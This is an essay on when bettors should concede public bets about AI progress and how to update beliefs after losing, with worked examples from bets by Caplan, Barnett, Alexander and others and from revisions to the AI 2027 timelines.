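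The case is also a problem for anyone who concedes out of distaste for technicalities. *Steyn on Our EU Bet* reports that Steyn accepted Caplan had won "fair and square", but readers of Caplan's later blog, Bet On It, disagreed about whether the win was a technicality. One said it was, since Britain left a month later. Another replied that the original argument was about whether the EU would collapse, so a loss for Caplan would have been the technicality. The second reader has the better case, because the EU never came near collapsing, even though Caplan came within a month of losing the bet.

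### Caplan's exam bet with Barnett

Caplan bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six exams by January 2029. Within about three months, his position looked much worse, because GPT-4 had got an A on a midterm on which ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100.

Barnett had given GPT-4 the same exam and graded its answers himself. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he reported a mark of 66, where an A needed 60, and wrote that he was not yet sure current AI could win the bet. Caplan gave GPT-4 a higher mark but still suspected that it might have seen his answers in training, so he tried an exam from a new course that had no earlier exams to learn from. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

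He did not concede. In April he said in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that losing was "a reasonable forecast" and that he was "just hoping to get lucky". The interviewer had told him that an AI had already got A's on five of the six exams, but it had taken only two. Conceding then would have made the mistake harder to correct.

Besides his 10–15% chance of winning by luck, Caplan pointed out that inflation kept reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. Both are sound financial reasons to wait. Under the terms Caplan published, Barnett paid his $500 at the start. The terms do not specify the final payment, but Barnett could gain nothing unless a win returned his $500 along with $500 of Caplan's. On that reading, Caplan would owe $1,000 if he lost, and conceding early meant giving up $100 to $150 in expected value. He would also have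 lost the use of the $1,000 for almost six years, which at 5% interest raises the total cost to between $320 and $360.

Caplan's estimate was probably too high. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, independently, it will get fewer than five A's about 11% of the time, which agrees with his figure. But Barnett chooses the AI, and he could wait until 2029 for a better one. With a 98% chance on each exam, the AI would fail only 0.6% of the time. In February 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, perhaps to allow for harsh grading or a dispute.

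Caplan writes and grades the exams himself, so he could influence the result in a way most losing bettors can't. One reader of Bet On It advised him to drop questions about what well-known people think, because AI is good at remembering that. Another said he could win by designing exams around the AI's weaknesses but had "lost the war", and should "just concede and pay it out". As partial protection, the terms let Barnett appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who can replace an unfair exam with an older one. There is no sign that Caplan has tried to bias the exams in his favor. Still, a bettor who judges their own bet has an extra reason to concede once the result looks clear, or at least to hand the grading to someone else.

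Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) reproduces Caplan's public promise to "admit defeat, pay promptly, and hold my tongue" when he loses a bet. The promise applies once he has lost, so he did not break it by waiting. When Metaculus launched the collection in March 2024, it said he had not lost a single bet. Metaculus' question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was still open that October, with a median forecast of January 2025. No later announcement that he has conceded or paid the exam bet is easy to find, which is weak evidence that he has done neither.

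Caplan immediately told everyone that he had been wrong about the speed of progress, and roughly how likely he was to lose. This told his readers most of what Barnett's readers learned from Barnett's concession, while Caplan kept the money and his remaining chance of winning.

### Alexander's image bet with Vitor

Pressure to end a bet early can also come from a winner who claims victory too soon. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a description but often got the relationships between them wrong. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to solve such problems. Vitor, a commenter on his blog, thought a real solution would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

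They bet $100 on five descriptions. On 1 June 2025, they would use the best image generator they could access, as chosen by Alexander, to make ten pictures from each description. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five, one picture was "correct in every particular". The writer Gwern would judge any dispute.

Three months later, Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* announced that Google's Imagen had won Alexander the bet. Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots and accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional raters check the pictures. They accepted only the picture with a cat in a top hat. They thought the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the farmer's red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander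 withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

| Date | Image generator | Descriptions correct | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Chen's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Chen's raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

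Outside forecasters also expected success too early. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that some generator would satisfy Chen during 2023, but none did. Alexander later cited a figure of 62% from prediction markets. One miss at 90% proves little about the forecasters, but a person in Vitor's position could easily have taken the 90% forecast as a reason to pay.

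Alexander eventually won easily. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five right at the first attempt, and it ends with Alexander asking Vitor to email him about the $100. If Vitor had conceded in September 2022, he would have named the right winner and lost no more money than he did anyway, but he would also have supported a false claim about when the ability arrived. Alexander had argued that Imagen's result showed AI progress was faster than expected, and that the ability had probably existed before the bet began. (Gary Marcus objected to Alexander's wider conclusions.) By the raters' scores, no generator they tested had reached the threshold even 19 months after the bet began. People who argue about timelines want to know when an ability arrives, and they can't learn that from a bet that ends early on a disputed result.

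A concession can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Barnett conceded two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, partly in reaction to it. Everyone following the bet had also seen the release, and someone who had already updated on it should have updated only a little further on the concession.

### When co-bettors disagree

People on the same side of a bet can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether they have lost. Stephen Hawking and Kip Thorne did so over a well-known physics bet. In 1997 they bet John Preskill that information that falls into a black hole is lost for good, while Preskill bet that it escapes as the black hole evaporates. The loser would give the winner an encyclopedia of the winner's choice.

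In July 2004 Hawking announced at a conference in Dublin that he had changed his mind, and he gave Preskill an encyclopedia of baseball. Thorne did not join him, because he wanted to study the argument in detail first. Preskill accepted the book, though he said he had not understood Hawking's talk.

The bet Hawking and Thorne made together had no deadline, and no experiment was likely to settle it in their lifetimes, so it could hardly end unless someone gave in. Most AI bets end on a set date anyway, so the case for conceding is weaker. But the split between Hawking and Thorne is more like what happens in an AI bet. Someone who heard only that Hawking had conceded might have thought the question was closed, though Thorne, who had taken the same side, remained unpersuaded.

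Barnett handled this well by saying that he was not asking Besiroglu to concede, and Besiroglu took another nine months to do so. Someone who concedes part of a shared stake should say that the payment covers only their part. The gift is then *p* times their part of the pot, and the co-bettor's chance of winning doesn't change. It also helps if the co-bettor publishes a probability at the same time, since readers would learn far more from seeing 5% and 30% than from seeing that one man paid and the other did not.

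### Why short-timelines bettors hold on

There is no well-known case of a short-timelines bettor conceding a bet on AI before its deadline. This may be partly because many of these bets are not yet due, and because AI progress since 2022 has mostly hurt those betting against short timelines. But short-timelines bettors also have little reason to concede, given the arithmetic of the bets.

Take again the bettor who starts with a 50% chance that an event will happen within 36 months, at a constant hazard rate. With a pot of $1,000, the gift in conceding changes as follows:

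| Time left without the event | Chance of winning | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 21% | $206 |
| 6 months | 11% | $109 |
| 1 month | 2% | $19 |

By the time a short-timelines bettor can concede without giving up much expected money, the deadline is so close that conceding saves little waiting. But a long-timelines bettor's chance of winning can suddenly drop to 5% when the bet still has years left, and that is when paying early saves the most attention and trouble.

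Prepaid bets make early concession even less attractive. The side that expects catastrophe already has the money, and conceding means repaying it early, with the premium. Colbourn, for instance, took his bet to have money for his cause sooner, but conceding would mean paying Grilo €20,000 before the end of 2027.

People who bet on short timelines can still tell others when their estimates fall. If donors or officials acted on a bettor's warning of imminent danger, they need to know if that bettor's estimate has dropped from 50% to 21%. The bettor can publish that update in a sentence, without paying anyone.

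### A procedure for deciding

1. **Estimate *p*.** Write down the chance of being right separately from the chance of winning on a technicality, and leave out the second if you would refuse such a win. Ask any co-bettor for their number before giving yours.
2. **Price the gift.** Multiply *p* by the pot and add the interest. Then name the benefit you expect from conceding and ask whether you would pay that much for it. An hour a month spent worrying about a $60 gift is a good reason to concede. A wish to look honest usually isn't, because publishing *p* does the same job.
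3. **Offer a settlement.** Start from *L* − *p*(*L* + *W*), and ask whether the other side would take less for money now. If they refuse, you can still wait or pay in full.
4. **State your reasons.** Publish *p*, say whether anything has yet met the resolution criteria, and say which claim you are giving up. If you are paying to be rid of the bet, say that too, so that nobody mistakes your impatience for evidence about AI.
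5. **Say whether the payment is reversible.** The simplest rule is that it is final. The growth bet between Moll and MacAskill works this way when it resolves: a qualifying figure settles it at once, even if officials later revise the figure. The alternative is to treat the payment as a deposit, which the other side returns, along with the winnings, if the original criteria favour you at the original deadline. You then keep your chance of winning and lose only the interest, about $64 on a $500 stake over 2.8 years at 5%. Helm-Burger's offer to Barnett was a loose version of this. A deposit needs written criteria, a named judge and an opponent who will still have the money.

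## Deciding which beliefs the loss should change

A bettor who concedes should say which claim they are giving up. A long-timelines bettor may have lost because the bet's proxy was easier than it looked, because AI advanced faster than they expected, or both. People on each side tend to favor the explanation that supports their own view of timelines, but the bettor can weigh the two more fairly by using their own probabilities.

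### How much a loss can show

Suppose a bettor gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, bets that AI will not reach some benchmark score, and loses. If transformative AI really is that close, AI would very probably have reached the score, so put the chance of losing in that case at 95%. Let *q* be the chance of losing if transformative AI is further away. After the loss, the chance that it arrives within ten years is

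(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × *q*).

If *q* is 60%, the likelihood ratio is about 1.6 and the answer is about 40%. If *q* is 20%, the ratio is about 4.75 and the answer is 67%. The same loss can therefore justify a shift of 10 points or 37, depending on how likely the bettor was to lose anyway. Bettors should write down *q* when they make the bet, because a loser who wants to keep their old view will be tempted to raise it afterwards.

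A loss can't raise the probability of any belief above its old probability divided by the chance of losing that the bettor gave in advance. If the bettor gave a 50% chance of losing, the loss can at most double a belief's probability. If they gave 20%, it can multiply that probability by up to five.

After losing, the bettor can examine the proxy. Suppose they had given a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and, independently, a 40% chance that the test is easier than people think.

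| AI progress | Test | Probability before | Chance of losing | Probability after losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Easy | 12% | 99% | 22% |
| Fast | Hard | 18% | 90% | 30% |
| Slow | Easy | 28% | 80% | 41% |
| Slow | Hard | 42% | 10% | 8% |

The loss makes both explanations more likely. The chance of fast progress rises from 30% to 51%, and the chance that the test is easy rises from 40% to 63%. If the bettor then reads the questions and finds them easy, the chance of fast progress falls to 35%, close to the original 30%. If the bettor finds them hard, the chance of fast progress rises to 79%.

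Someone who loses the bet and finds that the test was easy can keep most of their old view of AI. But they are judging their own excuse, and any test looks easier once a machine has passed it. It helps to ask someone else to rate how hard the questions were, or to rely on evidence from before the result.

### Barnett's two dates

In mid-2022, Barnett blamed the proxy, saying that the MATH benchmark had turned out to be easy. By December, he had moved closer to his opponent's view that Barnett had underrated existing models.

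He explained in *Updating my AI timelines* that he had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, in which one wrong step spoils the answer. Using ChatGPT and other models persuaded him that this was a much weaker barrier. He put the change down to his own earlier ignorance and did not think the model behind ChatGPT had major new abilities. His other reasons were:

- a forecasting model he had built gave a median of 2037 for transformative AI;
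- AI might speed up AI research in the short term;
- large companies might soon spend $10bn to $100bn on training, which he had discounted too heavily;
- almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines;
- he now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years, where he had imagined 20.

His new median was 2047, with about 2035 as the single most likely year. He defined transformative AI as world output growing more than 30% in a year, measured from its previous peak, or something of comparable significance. The median was much later than the most likely year because he allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance of being fundamentally wrong about the subject. Leaving those aside, he would "weakly bet" on a date before 2039.

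When Barnett conceded in March 2023, a commenter on his and Besiroglu's offer argued that 2047 was still far too late. The commenter saw the bet as a test of the claim that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and thought slow progress until 2026 would have disproved it. Because Barnett had conceded almost three years early, the commenter argued, he should now believe the claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029.

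Barnett replied that the answer depended on what "AGI" meant. Over the previous two years, his median date for AI getting high scores on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI transforming the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected impressive software to take a long time to change the world, because of regulation or setbacks such as war. He said his fundamental model hadn't changed, although current technology impressed him much more than before.

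The commenter's conclusion doesn't follow, because failing to disprove a claim is different from confirming it. Barnett had thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, so losing it could at most double his belief in the claim, for example from 10% to 20%. The commenter could fairly have replied that the surprise was that Barnett looked likely to lose after only eleven months. If Barnett had given that a 20% chance, his belief could rise from 10% to at most 50%, though weak benchmarks would justify a much smaller increase.

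Judging by Barnett's own numbers, most of his revision had little to do with the bet. His exam date moved by five years and his transformation date by 23, so the gap between them shrank from 40 years to 22. Subtracting medians is rough, but it implies that about 18 of the 23 years came from a change of mind about what happens after AI does well on exams. The shorter delay he now expected from regulation could explain much of that, and a bet on benchmarks can't test how long governments will delay a technology. The smaller gap is also hard to reconcile with his statement that his fundamental model was the same.

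The original claim behind the bet was about dangerous AI, but Barnett's reply also did not say when he expected it. He had written in December that AI could probably be dangerous well before it pushed growth above 30%. A reader of that post added that regulation might slow the use of AI across the economy without delaying the danger much. Barnett therefore had reason to expect dangerous AI well before 2047, but he did not say when in the December post either.

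Barnett's present view is hard to establish. The latest median that is easy to find comes from a 2025 Epoch AI podcast. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he expected American output to be growing by more than 5% a year in 10 to 15 years, between 2035 and 2040. His colleague Ege Erdil expected this to take 30 to 35 years or more, so Barnett, who had once offered a bet against short timelines, was now arguing for the shorter one. But 5% growth in one country is much easier to reach than 30% growth worldwide, so he could have given both dates without changing his mind. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how well-known forecasters' medians have changed since 2023, but it includes only Besiroglu, not Barnett.

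### What the image bet tested

A winner can also claim too much. When Alexander finally won his bet on image generators, he took it as a sign that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but rejected the wider claim. The bet's five image descriptions had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a company can train a model to handle any known set of examples without solving the general problem.

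Marcus tried new descriptions on GPT-4o, the model that had won Alexander the bet. He asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. The model failed four times in a row. On the first try it drew the person with both arms and the bear with two heads. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander another bet.

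Marcus's objection deserves weight because he made it before the result. In June 2022 he told Alexander that success on particular descriptions would not show a general ability. On Marcus's view, Alexander was fairly likely to win anyway, so the result is weak evidence against Marcus. It is much stronger evidence against Vitor, who had expected the problem to last far longer.

Memorising the examples probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Marcus himself found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2, and it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The examples on which he found it failed were harder than the descriptions in the bet, with more characters and stranger bodies. Those failures show that the model's ability had limits, but not that it had merely learned the five descriptions. To test that, someone would have to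 write new descriptions of the same difficulty and compare the success rates.

Alexander argued more broadly that understanding consists of matching deeper and deeper patterns, so a model that fails on a harder picture needs more of the same ability. One bet can't settle that argument, and neither can the bet Marcus proposed. Someone who searches for the hardest examples can keep finding failures long after a model does well on ordinary ones. A failure rate on descriptions that neither side picked would be more informative.

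### Cotra's ten forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, had to make a similar judgment about her own predictions. In January 2026 she chose ten tasks that AI couldn't yet do. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of becoming possible for AI by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. She scored the predictions on 13 August, almost five months early, in a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

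| Field | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: reached | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game: not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry: not reached |
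| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably reached | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO: reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal: reached "in spirit" |

The phrase "in spirit" glosses over a dispute. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra at first thought this settled the matter. Several people then told her that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. She decided she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics when she made the forecast. That is an honest account of what she meant, but if she had bet money on the original wording, she and her opponent would now need a judge to decide who won.

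Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. The number of milestones reached can't support that figure by itself. Her probabilities imply that five would be reached by the end of the year. If each milestone had a constant hazard rate, about 3.7 would be reached by mid-August, or about 4.6 if progress was 40% faster. She counted four, including the one "in spirit". Her estimate therefore depends on how far ahead each field seemed to her, which she judged with a lot of help from two AI models.

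Other forecasts by Cotra had failed more clearly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one about the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In January the record was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised her median to 24 in case the trend had sped up. By early March that forecast already looked clearly too low.

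In the same January post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had also put a 10% chance on AI taking over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026, and 5% on AI that outperforms the best human experts in every domain. She did not think the early milestones meant she should automatically raise these numbers. She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. People she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish.

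Her reasons are sound, and a mechanical increase would have been small anyway. If 1.4 years of progress fit into one year, a 10% annual chance of automating AI research becomes 1 − 0.9^1.4, or about 14%. Her 2025 record is another reason for caution, because she erred in both directions. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark but underestimated the leading AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting about $17bn when the reported figure was $30.5bn. Whether her record suggested slower or faster progress than she expected therefore depended on whether she looked at benchmarks or revenue.

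*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives separate forecasts for the proxy and the larger claim. ("SWE" is software engineering.) The author expected that by the end of the year AI would handle enormous programming tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas, and would succeed half the time on some that take a person years or even decades. The author's probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose much less, from about 15% to a little under 30%. That implies a likelihood ratio slightly above 2, which seems reasonable when the evidence comes from the kind of task that is easiest for AI.

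### The changing dates of AI 2027

Short-timelines forecasters have the opposite problem. When an event is late, they have to decide whether AI progress is slower than they thought or whether they are watching the wrong signs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate programming and then AI research during 2027, leading quickly to superintelligence. The deadline hasn't passed, but the authors have revised their dates several times and usually said why.

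Co-author Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's date matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. By the time they published in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Seven months later, in November, the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can fall before the median, as with Barnett's 2035 and 2047, but readers who saw only the scenario could reasonably have taken 2027 as the forecast.

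Later that month Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated the forecasters' longer timelines as settling the matter and wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027. In January 2026 Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report relaying The Guardian, said the forecasters now expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo commented that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. A good deal of the delay also came from a new forecasting model, in which AI helped researchers less before it could program entirely by itself.

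In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's predictions for 2025 against events and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's rapid takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This is a good way to update on a partial failure, because it uses many predictions at once and doesn't require waiting for a single deadline to pass.

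By April the forecasts were moving earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons, and the forecasters cut their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. They also cited the rapid spread of programming agents, including one product that reached $2.5bn in annualised revenue within nine months.

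One of Kokotajlo's changes was to reinterpret the proxy. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He lowered that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. So a good result led him to decide that a given score meant more, whereas Barnett had a bad result and decided that his test meant less than he had thought. Either judgment may be right, but both deserve the same scrutiny because each man made his after seeing the result.

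In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They added two measures to the time horizon: how much AI speeds up programmers, and how much revenue the leading AI company earns. All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. They also concede that they may have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their existing views. By their new estimate, reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

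The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. All the authors now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They meant AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

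How much they should have updated depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Suppose a reading this high has a 40% chance if a superhuman researcher is coming in 2027 and a 4% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a 30% belief to 81%. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the estimate would come out this high regardless of the true pace. The probabilities become 52% and 23%, the ratio falls to a little over 2, and the belief rises only to about 49%.

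Critics disagreed about the size of the update. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were making updates they should have made months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. If he is right, the report justified only a small part of the change.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks are poor proxies because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and so overstate what AI can do in real research. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam's objection is strongest against forecasts based on time horizons. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is a different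 kind of evidence, though it also relies on people judging something hard to measure.

Marcus's verdict of November 2025 now looks premature, whatever happens in 2027. The authors had lengthened their timelines, which is a reason to lower one's own estimate a little, but their prediction for 2027 hadn't yet failed. Declaring the scenario vindicated because its authors have returned to that date would be equally premature.

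### When an excuse is legitimate

Many people believe that a failed prediction makes its believers more committed. The idea owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, which describes a small group around Dorothy Martin near Chicago. Martin predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when nothing happened, the core members kept their beliefs and began seeking publicity and converts. The book attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

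Thomas Kelly challenged that account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly opened archives that include Festinger's papers. He found that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date, and that afterward Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily. Riecken, for instance, had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority and had influenced what they did at the crucial moment. Martin did keep some of her wider beliefs, since she spent decades relaying what she said were messages from other worlds. But one small group with researchers hidden inside it was always weak evidence for a general law, and if Kelly is right, the case doesn't support Festinger's law at all.

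Philip Tetlock's research on political experts is a better guide. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts how likely various outcomes were if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. He could then calculate how much each outcome should change their minds. Experts whose predictions had failed changed their minds much less than they should have by their own estimates, and they tended to give the same reasons. Some said they were wrong only about the timing. Others said they had almost been right. People who had expected Canada to break up, for example, could point to the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty. Still others said the conditions for their forecast had never been met.

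Tetlock accepted that such defences are sometimes correct. A forecaster who uses one is claiming that the failure was fairly likely even on their own view, and they should be able to show this with something they wrote before the result or with facts that a sceptic can check independently. They should also be willing to make a new forecast that could fail.

"Only the timing was wrong" is a fair defence for someone who gave the event a 50% chance within three years, because they gave the other 50% to it happening later or never. It doesn't help someone who said 90%. If that person moves the deadline back three years, says 90% again, and the event still doesn't happen, then both forecasts have failed, which had only a 1% chance by their own estimates.

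**"It almost happened."** A near miss counts if the forecaster treats narrow wins the same way. Caplan won his Brexit bet by 30 days and called himself lucky, so he could reasonably ask for the same allowance after a narrow loss. A benchmark score of 89% against a threshold of 90% is also a near miss, and anyone can check it, which is usually not true of a claim that the laboratories were close to a breakthrough.

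**"The conditions were not met."** This defense is fair only if the original forecast stated the conditions in enough detail for others to tell whether they were met. The AI 2027 team now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher after long pauses at the main laboratories, the team can fairly say that their forecast was not tested, but they can't claim credit for it either. If the pauses last only a few weeks, they will have to explain how such a short delay made the difference.

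## What a record of bets shows about calibration

A forecaster who loses one bet can often find an excuse, sometimes a sound one. A long run of losses is harder to excuse, and a long run of wins looks like skill, so people who argue for betting usually want bettors to make many bets and publish the results.

### The case for betting

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson argued that universities reward researchers more for telling a good story than for being right. He wanted scientists to back their claims with at least token bets, and someone to keep statistics on how well each of them did. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1915 that continents drift and died an outcast in 1930. Wegener could have offered to bet $1 against $4 that geologists would eventually accept his theory, which would have implied that he gave it at least a 20% chance. Critics who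 called the theory impossible would have had to take the bet or leave that estimate unchallenged.

People who make claims about AI rarely face that choice. In the comments on Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 offer, one person wrote that all seven milestones would happen by 2024 and was surprised that the pair would bet otherwise, but did not bet. By the end of 2024, AI had clearly met only the MATH condition. Another commenter, who works with robots, predicted that AI would reach neither the MATH score nor the olympiad gold even by 2030, but turned down a bet because he wasn't interested in betting money. Both commenters were wrong, and neither lost any money.

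The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) after Nate Silver, who published election forecasts at The New York Times, offered to bet a critic on that year's presidential election and the paper's public editor objected. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. In *Bets and Beliefs* he adds that people who may have to bet think more carefully before they speak. Barnett's case partly supports this, although he did his careful thinking late, reading the MATH problems nearly three months after he offered to bet on them.

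Bryan Caplan has done more than either economist to put the idea into practice. In *The Silence of the Bets*, he calls bets a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. He also promises not to shame people who lose to him, because he thinks they have more honour than people who only talk.

Hanson wanted to go further and create markets in which anyone could bet on a scientific question. According to *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), economists at the Stockholm School of Economics later set up such a market, where people bet on whether other researchers would replicate psychology findings. Anna Dreber and her colleagues reported that its prices correctly predicted the results of 29 of 41 studies. That is good evidence for pooling many people's bets, but it doesn't show that an onlooker can learn much about one person's beliefs from a single bet.

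### Objections and replies

A public bettor risks reputation as well as money, so a small bet can still mean something. Barnett worried that losing a $500 bet would destroy his credibility, and Caplan spent two years fretting over $100. Some people think such stakes are too small to mean anything. One reader of the 2022 offer called $1,000 "basically nothing these days", though another said it was a lot to him. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, which discusses Caplan's bets, suggested that people accept bad bets because $20 or $100 is a cheap way to make a statement. This objection is stronger when the bettor is anonymous and has no record to protect.

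A person who expects catastrophe may receive their winnings too late to use them. A prepaid bet deals with that. They could also bet on something that would make survival more likely, such as a legal moratorium on new data centres, because if they won, they would be more likely to live to spend the money. But the bettor would then accept worse odds than their beliefs justify, so onlookers would overestimate how likely the bettor thinks a moratorium is.

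People also bet for publicity. In June 1988, the London astrophysicist Piers Corbyn began betting against the bookmaker William Hill, at odds based on official forecasts, to draw attention to his unusual theory of the weather. William Hill took the bets for publicity too. According to Hanson, the bookmaker got tired of losing and changed its odds. So repeated bets can change the odds one side offers, even if both sides want attention.

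Someone may also bet as a hedge. A programmer who would lose their job to AI might bet on fast progress even if they thought they had a 20% chance of winning and needed 25% to break even, because the money would arrive when they needed it. Hanson thought insurance against technological change was a good use for such bets, but hedging makes them harder to interpret. Tabarrok's *Bets and Beliefs* describes how Noah Smith, another economist, arranged his bets so that he couldn't lose, so nobody could infer his beliefs from them. Tabarrok replied that this is usually difficult because many bets, such as one he made with Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, have no close substitute in any market. A bet on a dishwashing robot would be equally hard to offset, but the people who bet on American economic growth could hedge part of their risk with shares.

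Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, thinks an obligation to bet would be a tax on ideas. He suggested that scholars reveal their investments instead, since those are their real bets. Caplan, in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax*, answered that the obligation taxes only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when someone offers constructive criticism. He added that investments cover a narrow range of questions and bundle them together. This is true of AI, since shares in an AI company can rise because it sells a useful product, whether or not transformative AI is near.

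The most important objection for calibration is that the odds someone accepts show only a minimum or maximum for the probability they believe. Tabarrok answered that a forecaster should be willing to take either side of a bet. Silver's model made Obama the favourite at odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, so Silver could offer to bet at those odds and let a coin flip decide which candidate he backed. Tabarrok also proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary on a random side and tell him which one only after the election.

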